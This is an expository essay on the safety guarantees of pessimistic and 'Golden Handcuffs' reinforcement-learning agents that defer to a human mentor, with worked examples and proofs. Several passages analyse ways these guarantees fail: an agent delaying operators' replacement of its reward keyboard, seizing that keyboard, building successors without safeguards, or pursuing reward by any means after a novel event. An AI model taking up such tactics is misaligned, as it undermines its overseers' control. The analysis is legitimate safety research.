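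The agent has to see the results for itself because it does not treat the mentor's choices as evidence about the world. If the mentor avoids a red button, the agent learns that the mentor avoids red buttons but does not change its beliefs about the button.

Theorem 5, which underlies both corollaries, applies to any pair of world-model and mentor-model, not just the true one, as long as both keep some minimum posterior probability. For any such pair, the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor-model would in that world-model, up to a vanishing margin. Corollary 7 follows because once no surviving pair predicts noticeably more reward than the agent already gets, $X$ can exceed $Y$ only slightly. Since $Z$ is always positive, the chance that it is smaller than this difference falls to 0.

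### Plans the agent never carries out

The argument treats $Y$, the pessimistic value of the agent's best plan, as the value of what the agent goes on to do. But the agent replans at every step, and with several world-models in the set, it may keep abandoning its plans.

In one example, a light shows red or green at random before each choice, and the agent has three actions. Waiting always gives a reward of 0.4. Betting gives 1 on one colour and 0 on the other, but the agent does not know which colour wins. The mentor's action in fact gives 0.6 every time, but half of the agent's world-models predict that it would bring 0 forever. This makes four world-models. Each has probability 1/4 and $\beta = 0.8$, so all four are in the set.

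The light is now red. If the agent bets at once, it gets 0 in the worst case, but it learns which colour wins. It can then bet on that colour and wait on the other, for an average of 0.7. The pessimistic value of this plan is $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$. Alternatively, the agent can wait now and bet at the next light, whatever its colour. That bet is worth 0.5 in every world-model, because the colour is still open, and the plan's pessimistic value is

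$$0.01\times 0.4 + 0.0099\times 0.5 + 0.9801\times 0.7 \approx 0.695.$$

So the agent waits, and when the next light comes on, it faces the same choice and waits again. It plans to earn 0.695 but earns 0.4 forever. Following the mentor is worth at most 0.6, less than the agent plans to earn, so it never asks, although the mentor would have earned 50% more than the agent does.

Corollary 6 therefore fails for this agent. Corollary 7 holds because the agent never defers, but its proof depends on the same theorem. The reasoning works whenever the value of the agent's best plan approaches the value of its actual behaviour, and both corollaries should be read as assuming this condition. The algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix, which takes a new minimum at every step, also avoids this failure. It assumes the losing colour for every future bet, so $Y$ is only 0.4. With $Z$ uniform between 0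 and 2, the agent asks the mentor about once every 20 steps, sees that the mentor's action yields a reward of 0.6, and adopts it.

### No timetable, and no charge for past mistakes

Even where the results hold, they give no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor. An agent could do worse than its mentor for a trillion steps and still satisfy Corollary 6. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for general environments in 2020 were bounds on errors in predicting the results of an agent's own behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen proved a rate for their own agent in 2026.

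The agent might never stop deferring, even though its probability of deferring goes to 0. In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's online summary, Rohin Shah writes that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, but warns that he had not fully worked through the mathematics. Cohen and Hutter prove this only for deferrals caused by the zero condition. If the probability of deferring at step $t$ were $1/t$, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps, about 21 times in the first billion, and infinitely often overall. If it were $1/t^2$, the agent would ask fewer than two times on average, ever. Corollary 7 allows both. The difference may matter little to a human mentor, since requests become ever rarer either way, but a designer could not set a date after which the mentor may leave.

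A more serious limitation is that both values in Corollary 6 start from the agent's own history, $h_{<t}$. Suppose an agent wrecks the factory's machine on its tenth step, and nobody can earn more than 0.1 there afterwards. If the agent and the mentor would both earn 0.1 in the wrecked factory, the agent counts as having matched its mentor, even though the mentor would have kept the machine running and earned 0.7. Plaut and colleagues object to standards of this kind because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They place Cohen and Hutter's performance result in the same category as asymptotic optimality. Their own measure of regret starts the agent and the mentor from the same state and includes the effects of each one's own actions.

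Cohen and Hutter justify not giving a regret bound by arguing that traps make such bounds impossible in general environments. That is true when regret is measured against the best possible policy. But an agent that always defers has no regret relative to its mentor, so traps alone do not rule out a regret bound against the mentor. The difficulty is achieving one while asking the mentor less and less often, and Plaut and colleagues need extra assumptions to do so. Without such a bound, the pessimistic agent's protection against early disasters has to come from its separate safety guarantee.

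### Can the agent surpass its mentor?

An imitation learner, a program that copies what it has seen the mentor do, would also be expected to match the mentor while asking less and less. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this, and say the key value of their proposal is that the agent will plausibly do significantly better than some mentors.

They can show this for a toy case, in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. By Theorem 15, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. The proof starts from Corollary 6, so it needs the same condition. Once the agent's value is close to 3/4 or higher, every late stretch of its life must be worth nearly that much, including stretches that begin with tails. But an agent that alternated tails, heads, tails, heads from such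 a point would get only

$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

which is 0.7487 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is less than 3/4 because the lower reward always comes first. No other sequence does better without heads pulling ahead of tails at some point, so to reach 3/4 the agent must choose heads more often than the mentor does.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny. At this discount factor, the proof guarantees only that the agent chooses heads at least about 50.07 per cent of the time. An agent whose world-models all predicted that heads pays more would choose heads every time and earn 1, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

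Cohen and Hutter introduced the example for a different reason, to test whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1. The example shows that it does not. An observer might start with even odds between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.2, so 26 heads in a row would make the observer more than 99 per cent sure the coin is biased. The probability that the mentor's own flips would ever wrongly make the observer that sure is at most about 1 in 99. An agent that does better than its mentor has to behave differently, and an outside observer can sometimes detect the difference.

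For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They suggest that an agent with 99 per cent pessimism should roughly act on any regularity in its environment that it considers more than 99 per cent likely to be real. They tentatively say that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are, given what they have seen, 99 per cent likely to be more than coincidence. If so, an extremely cautious agent could still have plenty of room to improve on a human mentor.

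People plausibly overlook such patterns, but it is less clear that the agent would use them. $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ contains whole world-models, ranked by their individual probabilities, so even when a pattern is very likely, models that lack it can still rank near the top. Suppose 1,000 world-models with a probability of 0.00099 each all contain the pattern, and a single model with a probability of 0.01 lacks it. The pattern is 99 per cent likely, but the model without it ranks first and enters the set at every value of $\beta$. Useful plans also tend to rely on several patterns. If a plan needs five independent patterns, each 99.5 per cent likely, the chance that all five are real is 97.5 per cent, so a 99 per cent pessimist has to consider a world in which at least one of them fails.

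Cohen and Hutter also argue that an agent with almost no pessimism would be close to optimal and should easily beat people, who are not close to optimal. More pessimistic agents should still beat people modestly, "absent any large performance discontinuities" as pessimism increases. Nobody has proved that such jumps don't occur, and they are easy to produce. In the factory example, the agent switches from the scheme to the routine once $\beta$ reaches 0.90, and its value in the most probable world-model drops from 0.95 to 0.6. Even an agent with almost no pessimism might not easily beat people, because an agent that is optimal by its own beliefs can still get only half the available reward, as AIXI did with the risky action.

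In the online summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen writes that more pessimism would almost certainly make the agent less likely to exceed human performance, though he had not tried to prove it. He adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that with $\beta$ high enough for safety, it might never become particularly superhuman. Ebtekar and Cohen concede a similar limit for their agent, which treats good and bad novelties alike. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, achieving it would be unprecedented, and the agent's caution may prevent it. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that these mentors are safe.

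## The guarantee against unprecedented events

An agent can satisfy Corollary 6 even after wrecking the factory, so Cohen and Hutter needed a separate result to show that their agent is safe. They prove in Theorem 11 that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause something that has not happened before. The designers do not have to list the disasters they fear or define what makes an outcome bad.

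### What counts as an event

An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens at time $t$ if the history so far, followed by the action just chosen, belongs to the set ($h_{<t}a_t \in E$). It is unprecedented if it has not happened at any earlier timestep.

The simplest events depend only on the latest action, such as pressing a red button. Others depend on the whole history, such as running a machine for ten hours without a break. An event can also concern an action's likely consequences. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition and gives the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House.

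The theorem applies only if a computer can decide quickly enough whether $E$ has happened. Cohen and Hutter let the agent's set of world-models, $\mathcal{M}$, contain every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. The time limit for recognising $E$ is a little tighter than the one for world-models. Suppose a world-model may take time proportional to $t^3$ to produce its first $t$ observations and rewards. The check for $E$ at step $t$ may then take time proportional to $t^2$, because repeating it at every step takes time proportional to $t^3$ in total. If the limit for world-models allows any polynomial in $t$, the tighter limit makes no difference.

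### Theorem 11

For any such event,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

"Never the first to cause $E$" means that at every timestep before $E$ has a precedent, either $E$ does not happen or the mentor chose the action. The probability covers the agent's whole life and accounts for chance events in the true world $\mu$, the agent's random decisions to defer, and the mentor's choices. As before, $\beta$ is the pessimism parameter and $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. The positive number $c_E$ depends on the event and reflects how the prior of one particular rival world-model compares with the prior of the true one.

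Since neither $c_E$ nor $w(\mu)$ depends on $\beta$, the designers can bring the guarantee as close to certainty as they like by raising $\beta$ towards 1. But they must choose an event, or at least a lower bound for $c_E$, before they choose $\beta$, because no single $\beta$ below 1 works for all events. Cohen therefore states the result for "any given novel event" that the mentor would never cause.

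### The twin world

The rival world-model is a twin of the true one, and the proof shows that the agent cannot get rid of it.

1. Take the true world-model $\mu$ and change one thing. Until $E$ happens, the new model $\mu_E$ makes exactly the same predictions as $\mu$. Once $E$ happens, it predicts a reward of 0 forever. A program can run $\mu_E$ by running $\mu$ and checking for $E$ at every step, so $\mu_E$ is also in $\mathcal{M}$ and has a prior above 0. The constant in the theorem is $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.
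2. As long as $E$ has not happened, no evidence can separate the twins. Both gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same factor. Hence $w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t}) = c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$.
3. The truth's posterior is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to $w(\mu)/k$ or below is at most $1/k$, whatever policy the agent follows.
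4. The world-models outside the agent's set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ have a total probability below $1-\beta$. A model with a probability above $1-\beta$ must therefore be inside. So the twin stays in the set as long as $c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t}) > 1-\beta$.
5. With the twin in the set, any policy whose next action would cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses. In neither case does the agent itself cause $E$.
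6. The agent can therefore be the first to cause $E$ only if the truth's posterior falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. That is a fall by a factor of $k = c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$, and by step 3 its probability is at most $1/k$, which is the fraction in the theorem.

Step 3 applies Doob's martingale inequality to the reciprocal of the truth's posterior, whose expected value never rises, as explained under Lemma 3. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this reciprocal to a share price. If a share's expected price never rises, the share has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever rising a hundredfold. Otherwise an investor could buy it, wait for the rise, sell, and make a profit on average.

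The argument involves only the agent's next action, so it does not matter whether the agent carries out its plans. That question was the weak point in the proof about performance.

In the factory example, a favourable sensor reading removed $\nu_2$, the model in which the new scheme wrecks the machine, from the agent's set, and the agent switched to the scheme. No sensor reading can remove a twin. Suppose $\nu_1$ is true, and its twin predicts zero reward forever once anyone runs the machine above its usual speed. With $c_E = 0.001$, the reading that raises the weight of $\nu_1$ from 0.90 to 0.944 also raises the twin's weight from 0.0009 to about 0.00094. An agent with $\beta = 0.9995$ keeps the twin in its set and does not adopt the scheme, however good the readings are, because only a demonstration could refute the twin.

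The twin does not have to be plausible. It includes no mechanism by which a faster machine would end all reward, and the agent needs no reason to think the speed is dangerous. The twin therefore blocks beneficial novelties as readily as harmful ones.

### How high β has to be

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the twin's prior, so the risk is at most $1-\beta$ divided by that prior. Suppose $c_E = 0.001$ and $w(\mu) = 0.01$, which makes the twin's prior $10^{-5}$. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent then requires $1-\beta = 10^{-7}$, or $\beta = 0.9999999$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the probability of safety is $-999$.

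Cohen and Hutter point out that the designers can loosen the requirement on $\beta$ by letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions. The posterior after this training becomes the new prior. If it gives the true world-model a probability of 0.5, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires only $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-6}$. This figure holds only if training has raised the probability that far, which nobody can check directly without knowing which world-model is true. Ebtekar and Cohen later proved a similar guarantee that does not depend on the environment's complexity.

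Training does not change $c_E$ until $E$ happens. Its size depends on how hard $E$ is to describe. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program, $c_E$ depends on how much code it takes to turn a world-model into its twin. For a similar construction, Cohen and colleagues show that the ratio of the two priors is at least $2^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of added bits and includes the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$. A $c_E$ of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits.

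| Extra program length | $c_E$ | Truth's probability at the start | $1-\beta$ for a 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.5 | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| 30 bits | $9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.5 | $5\times10^{-12}$ |
| 100 bits | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 0.5 | $4\times10^{-33}$ |

One hundred bits is less than 13 characters of ordinary text. A usable description of a real disaster would be much longer, unless the programming language already had the right concepts built in. The theorem shows that a high enough $\beta$ exists but gives designers little practical help in choosing one.

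On the other hand, one $\beta$ protects against many events at once, because the guarantee can fail for any of them only if the same thing happens: the truth's posterior falls too far. If the posterior stays above $(1-\beta)/c$, the set contains the twin of every unprecedented event with $c_E \ge c$. With the figures in the table's second row, the agent therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never being the first to cause any event with a $c_E$ of 0.001 or more. The remaining risk, at most 1 per cent, is for all these events combined.

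There cannot be many such events, though. If the truth has a probability of 0.5, the twins' probabilities add up to at most 0.5. Each twin with $c_E \ge 0.001$ has a probability of at least 0.0005, so there are at most 1,000 of them.

Some of these events are unavoidable. Every possible action causes the event "It is now timestep 1,024", for example, so every policy then has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent asks its mentor. Simple new events also run out slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

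Bengio and colleagues note that the bound in step 3 cannot be improved in general. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives some reward a 1 per cent chance, while nearly all the other probability belongs to models that are certain of the reward. If the reward comes, the true model's posterior drops to about 0.0001, so a hundredfold fall has a probability of 1 in 100. But even if the agent loses the twin, it may not cause $E$, because it may have no incentive to or another model in its set may still predict low reward. The real risk could therefore be far below the theorem's limit.

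An experiment by Bengio and colleagues roughly illustrates the difference. A program chose among ten actions and had 1,024 hypotheses about their rewards, with any reward above a threshold counting as harm. It kept a set of plausible hypotheses, chosen by a slightly different rule from Cohen and Hutter's, and used the highest probability of harm that any of them predicted as its estimate. With small sets, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theory guaranteed. But it was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, so the good overall result came from the less dangerous actions. A designer who relaxed $\beta$ because the agent seemed safe on average could likewise overlook underestimates of the risk from more dangerous actions.

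### Two corollaries

Corollary 12 applies the theorem to the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take, meaning one to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0. The mentor can never cause this event, so it happens only if the agent is the first to cause it. Therefore, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent only ever takes actions the mentor might have taken also approaches 1, provided a program can decide fast enough which actions the mentor would never take.

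The corollary applies only to things the mentor would never do. If a human mentor would press the red button once in a million deferrals, the corollary does not stop the agent from pressing it at every step. Also, $c_E$ could be extremely small for a human mentor, because the twin has to include a program that recognises what that mentor would never do.

Cohen and colleagues show that a twin can also undermine safety. Their agent maximises reward but must stay close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted human. Every model of the human has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means. The human's past behaviour cannot rule out this twin, so the imitation gives it some probability. Once the event occurs, the agent can pursue reward this way while staying close to the imitation. The pessimistic agent cannot rule out its twin hypothesis either,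 but that hypothesis predicts punishment, so it makes the agent more careful.

Corollary 14 concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps earn reward later. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future situation, a policy causes the event and still has a value above 0 at that moment. While the twin is in the set, no policy that causes an unprecedented event in the relevant class has a pessimistic value above 0 at that moment. So, with at least the probability given in Theorem 11, such events are of no use to the agent. For example, if nobody has ever seized the keyboard on which the operators enter rewards, the agent would gain nothing by seizing it.

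Cohen and Hutter describe this result as fairly trivial, and it doesn't address the incentive the agent may have to prevent unprecedented events. Suppose the operators plan to replace the keyboard, and the agent would see them do it. One twin predicts zero reward forever after the agent sees the replacement. When the agent judges its policies by that twin, delaying the replacement looks better than allowing it. The theorem also rules out simple, unprecedented ways of interfering, but persuasion and delay may have plenty of precedents.

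### Where the guarantee runs out

Theorem 11 covers an event only at the moment when an action causes it. Suppose the agent loosens a bolt, and the machine falls apart 459 steps later. Let $E$ be the event that the history shows a wrecked machine. Once the wreck is visible, every possible action counts as causing $E$, so the agent finds all its policies worthless and defers. The mentor then chooses the action that formally causes $E$, so the theorem's guarantee holds even though the agent loosened the bolt.

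The twin discourages the agent from loosening the bolt, but the effect is weaker the later $E$ happens. Under the twin, a plan that leads to $E$ after ten steps earns only the reward from those steps, which is worth at most 0.096 at a discount factor of 0.99. If $E$ comes after 459 steps, the plan can keep 99 per cent of its value.

A better choice of event is "this action will probably lead to a wrecked machine". It happens when the agent loosens the bolt, and the theorem covers it even if no human would notice the danger. Describing this event need not take much extra code, because the twin already contains a program for the true world. But the number of possible futures explodes, just as it does in the agent's own planning. Unless the world allows shortcuts, computing whether the event has happened takes longer than the model class permits.

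Ebtekar and Cohen raise a related problem for their own agent, which might build a successor that lacks its safeguards. A mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, the theorem could ensure that the agent is not the first to launch such a program, but it would not cover what the program did afterwards.

If recognising an event takes too much time or memory, its twin is not in $\mathcal{M}$ and the theorem does not apply at any $\beta$. A larger model class covers more events but is even harder to compute with. Cohen and Hutter note that $\mathcal{M}$ need not be a complexity class, as long as it contains the twin of each of its members for the relevant events. The designers of a small practical system could add such twins by hand, but only for dangers they had thought of. They would also have to keep each twin as a separate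 hypothesis, because merging it into a larger model would weaken the agent's caution, as in the factory example.

Precedents can also mislead the agent. Suppose the mentor once opened a valve while the tank was empty, and nothing bad followed. This immediately refutes the twin that predicted zero reward after the valve's first opening, so the agent may now open the valve when the tank is full. "Opening the valve with the tank full" and "opening the valve for the second time" are still unprecedented and have their own twins, but these events take longer to describe. If the first needs ten more bits than "opening the valve", its $c_E$ is about a thousand times smaller, so $1-\beta$ must be about a thousand times smaller too. Whether the agent draws the right distinction therefore depends on how high the designers set $\beta$, and the theorem gives no priority to the distinctions that matter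 to people.

The guarantee also doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. Cohen and colleagues observe that a trusted policy need only be trustworthy in avoiding the particular outcomes that concern the designers. Even this may be hard to achieve. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster at each deferral has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing one in 1,000 deferrals, far more than the 1 per cent risk allowed for the agent. The agent also asks for help in unfamiliar situations, where people are probably more likely to err. And the mentor has to start from wherever the agent's earlier actions have led, a difficulty that Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge for their own design. The mentor may therefore take over in a dangerous situation that they would have avoided.

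A mentor's mistake also sets a precedent. If the mentor accidentally enters a maximum reward at the keyboard, the agent sees that doing so does not lead to zero reward. That observation rules out the twin that would have stopped the agent from trying it.

Finally, the true world may not be in $\mathcal{M}$. Then $w(\mu) = 0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee. But some of the protection may survive, because only step 3 of the proof requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. A false world-model also has a twin in which $E$ is just as worthless, and the twin's probability stays a constant fraction of the model's until $E$ happens. Suppose the agent has 50 world-models, all false, plus a twin of each with $c_E = 0.001$. At least one of the 50 always has a probability of nearly 0.02, so its twin has nearly 0.00002. If $1-\beta = 10^{-5}$, this is above the threshold, so the set always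 contains such a twin. The agent will then never be the first to press the red button, whatever the true world is like, unless it sees something to which all its models had assigned probability zero.

This works for events that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action alone. It does not work for "this action will probably wreck the machine" if none of the agent's models can predict what wrecks machines. With infinitely many false models, the posterior might also spread out until no twin had enough probability to stay in the set. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the posterior settles on the models closest to the truth. An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so its posterior may not settle this way. Any practical agent would also have to estimate its posterior with a learned model,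 and Bengio and colleagues list correcting for the errors in such estimates as an open problem.

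## Caution from an expected-value maximiser with much to lose

Like AIXI, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages value over all its world-models and follows the policy with the highest average, rather than planning for the worst case. Its caution comes from one change to its prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose, say 1,000. Nobody ever has to give this reward, because the agent only has to consider it possible to be cautious.

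The name "Golden Handcuffs" comes from a business term for pay so generous that an employee dare not leave. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 from the factory's usual routine and 0.95 from the new, faster scheme, unless the scheme brings the minimum reward forever. If the minimum were 0, the agent would try the scheme as long as it thought that outcome less than 37 per cent likely. With a minimum of $-1{,}000$, a probability of 0.035 per cent, about 1 in 2,900, is enough to make it stick to the routine.

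### Why the reward range matters

The agent's caution comes from the gap between the rewards it gets and the worst it thinks possible. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With $L = 1{,}000$, one could add 1,000 to every reward and divide by 1,001. The possible rewards would then run from 0 to 1 as before, but the agent would never actually receive less than 0.999.

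*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports a related effect in experiments with neural networks, where adding a positive constant to every reward made learners stick more closely to what they knew and adding a negative one made them explore. The constant should not change which policy is best, but it acts like a change to the network's starting guess for the value of everything it has yet to learn. The paper offers no theory of how large the constant should be.

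The normal rule about units has an exception. Some programs in a universal prior stop producing observations and rewards, and the usual convention treats this as the agent's death, with a reward of 0 from then on. *Death and Suicide* shows that death is then the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between $-1$ and 0, so the agent seeks it. An agent trying to avoid $-L$ could likewise prefer an ending worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. One way to calculate value on this view, the Choquet integral, assumes the worst about whatever is unknown, although they add that the view does not by itself justify pessimism. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on safety deferrals, described below, holds under either convention because its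 proof already counts a missing reward as negative.

### When a mentor takes over

The agent can have several mentors. When none of them is in charge, it does one of three things:

- If the highest expected value that any policy could achieve is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action. This is the safety trigger.
- With probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over control for a stretch of $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps.
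- Otherwise, it takes the first action of its own best policy.

Real rewards are never negative, so an agent with accurate beliefs would never calculate a value below 0. A value of $-1$ means that the agent takes some danger seriously. If it expected a reward of 1 at every step barring disaster, a 0.2 per cent chance of getting $-1{,}000$ at every step forever would lower the value to about $-1$, because $1 - 1{,}001 \times 0.002 \approx -1$. The trigger depends only on the value of the best available policy. If a new scheme looks dangerous but the routine still looks safe, the agent keeps to the routine and does not defer.

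The random stretches are for learning. They become rarer and longer over time, as the table shows for a discount factor of 0.9. The last column gives the proof's upper bound on the share of the first $T$ steps taken up by random stretches, which is $\frac{\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)\,T^{1/3}}$.

| Steps so far | Chance of starting a stretch | Length of a stretch | Share of time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
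| $10^6$ | 1 per cent | 23 steps | 35 per cent |
| $10^9$ | 0.1 per cent | 35 steps | 5 per cent |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01 per cent | 46 steps | 0.7 per cent |

The bound doesn't account for interference between stretches, so the real share after a million steps is probably closer to a quarter than a third. A more farsighted agent needs much more of its mentors' time. At a discount factor of 0.99, the stretches are ten times as long, and the bound after a billion steps is 52 per cent.

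The mentor's share of the time falls towards zero, but the mentor's stretches of work never stop recurring. By the billionth step, even the 5 per cent in the table amounts to about 50 million steps. The schedule also does not depend on whether the agent has anything left to learn, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent asks less often when the mentor seems to have little to offer.

### Measuring novelty by stopping complexity

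The safety result needs a measure of how unusual the present moment is. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain this measure in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with the example of telling a driver where to leave a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" requires about $\log_2 N$ bits, or 20 bits for the millionth exit. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" does not count, because the driver cannot know which exit that is until after passing it.

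The road corresponds to the agent's history, which a program reads one bit at a time. The stopping complexity of a history $x$ is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly at its end, without looking at what comes next:

$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{|p| : p \text{ reads all of } x \text{ and halts without reading further}\}.$$

A short program can detect the first time anyone runs the factory's machine above its usual speed, so that moment has low stopping complexity. An ordinary moment in the middle of the routine usually has high stopping complexity, because a program has to count up to it.

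Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced stopping complexity, which they called "time complexity", in *Universal probability-free prediction*. They were formalising the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations must be able to refute a scientific law. They represent a law by the sequences of observations that would refute it, so each law is also a rule for stopping when it is refuted. Stopping complexity is therefore low at a moment when observations refute a simple law, such as "this machine never runs above its usual speed".

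Such moments are rare. Andreev and colleagues show that any one history contains fewer than $2^n$ moments with a complexity below $n$ bits, because there are fewer than $2^n$ programs that short and each can halt only once along a given history. An agent therefore meets at most 1,023 moments with a complexity below 10 bits, even if it runs forever.

A repeated event gradually becomes less novel. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether an event $E$ is happening. The $n$th occurrence of $E$ has stopping complexity at most $K(E)$ plus the number of bits needed to specify $n$, plus a constant. Specifying the thousandth occurrence takes up to about 17 extra bits.

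### Why a novel moment lowers expected value

The proof uses the stopping probability, $M_{\text{stop}}(x)$, which is closely related to $K_{\text{stop}}$. It is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of $x$. If a 10-bit program halts there, the stopping probability is at least $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, and any other programs that halt there add to it.

The agent's prior is equivalent to running a universal computer on a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, and some of these programs contain a trap.

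1. A certain opening sequence of $k$ bits tells the computer to run two further programs side by side. One simulates an ordinary world and supplies the observations and rewards. The other only reads the history, and if it ever halts, all rewards from then on are $-L$. A random program begins with this sequence with probability $2^{-k}$.
2. Until the reading program halts, the trap has no effect. A trapped world therefore fits the agent's observations exactly as well as the ordinary world inside it.
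3. The reading program halts at the present moment with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$. Whatever the agent has seen, its posterior probability of receiving $-L$ forever from now on is therefore at least $2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$.
4. In that case, the value of any policy is $-L$. Otherwise it is at most 1. The best expected value is therefore at most $1-(L+1)\,2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$, which is $-1$ or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ge 2^{k+1}/(L+1)$.

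When the agent observes something sufficiently novel, such as the first smoke ever to come from the machine, it therefore hands control to the mentor at once. The mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down. The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. If the action would create a sufficiently novel moment, its expected value is at most $-1$. The agent then prefers another action or, if it has nothing better, the safety trigger calls a mentor.

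These trapped worlds resemble the twin in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. Bad luck can remove that twin from the pessimistic agent's set, but Ebtekar and Cohen's agent adds up the traps in all its world-models. If the true model loses probability to a false one, the false one has traps too, so the total does not fall below the limit in step 3. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee therefore holds with certainty, even if the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses.

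### How large L has to be

For a particular event $E$, Ebtekar and Cohen's Corollary 6 states that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

is enough to ensure that the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. The constant $C$ is the same for all events. It depends on the programming language, and the proof gives no figure for it.

A larger $L$ also makes the agent wait for more precedents. When it acts for itself, it can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

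$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If $L$ is 120 times the minimum, for example, the agent will not cause any of the first ten occurrences. A single reckless or accidental demonstration by a mentor would then not be enough for the agent to do the same, though it might be if $L$ were close to the minimum.

Like Theorem 11, the corollary covers only the action that completes the event, and the deterrent weakens the further away the event is. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving $-1{,}000$ forever lowers a plan's value by about 2 if the event is immediate, but by only about 0.02 if it is 459 steps away.

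### The price of a larger L

A larger $L$ also means more deferrals. Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 3 limits the expected number of times that the safety trigger calls a mentor over the agent's whole life:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety deferrals}] \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-100}$, roughly the prior of a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 693,000 steps. For a world that takes a million bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 billion steps.

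The theorem holds because negative rewards never come, so world-models that predict them lose probability to those that do not. The agent's best expected value can fall to $-1$ only if its world-models give negative rewards a probability of at least $1/L$, averaged over the future with the usual discounting. At each step, the agent gives some probability to the next reward's being negative. Because the true world-model starts with a weight of at least $w(\mu)$, the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, or about 69 for a 100-bit world. Predictions of more distant negative rewards take longer to disprove, which accounts for the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

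The limit is proportional to $L$, and the sufficient $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. The table keeps $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$.

| $K(E)+C$ | $L$ that suffices | Limit on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 710,000 |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 727 million |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 744 billion |
| 100 bits | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $8.8\times10^{32}$ |

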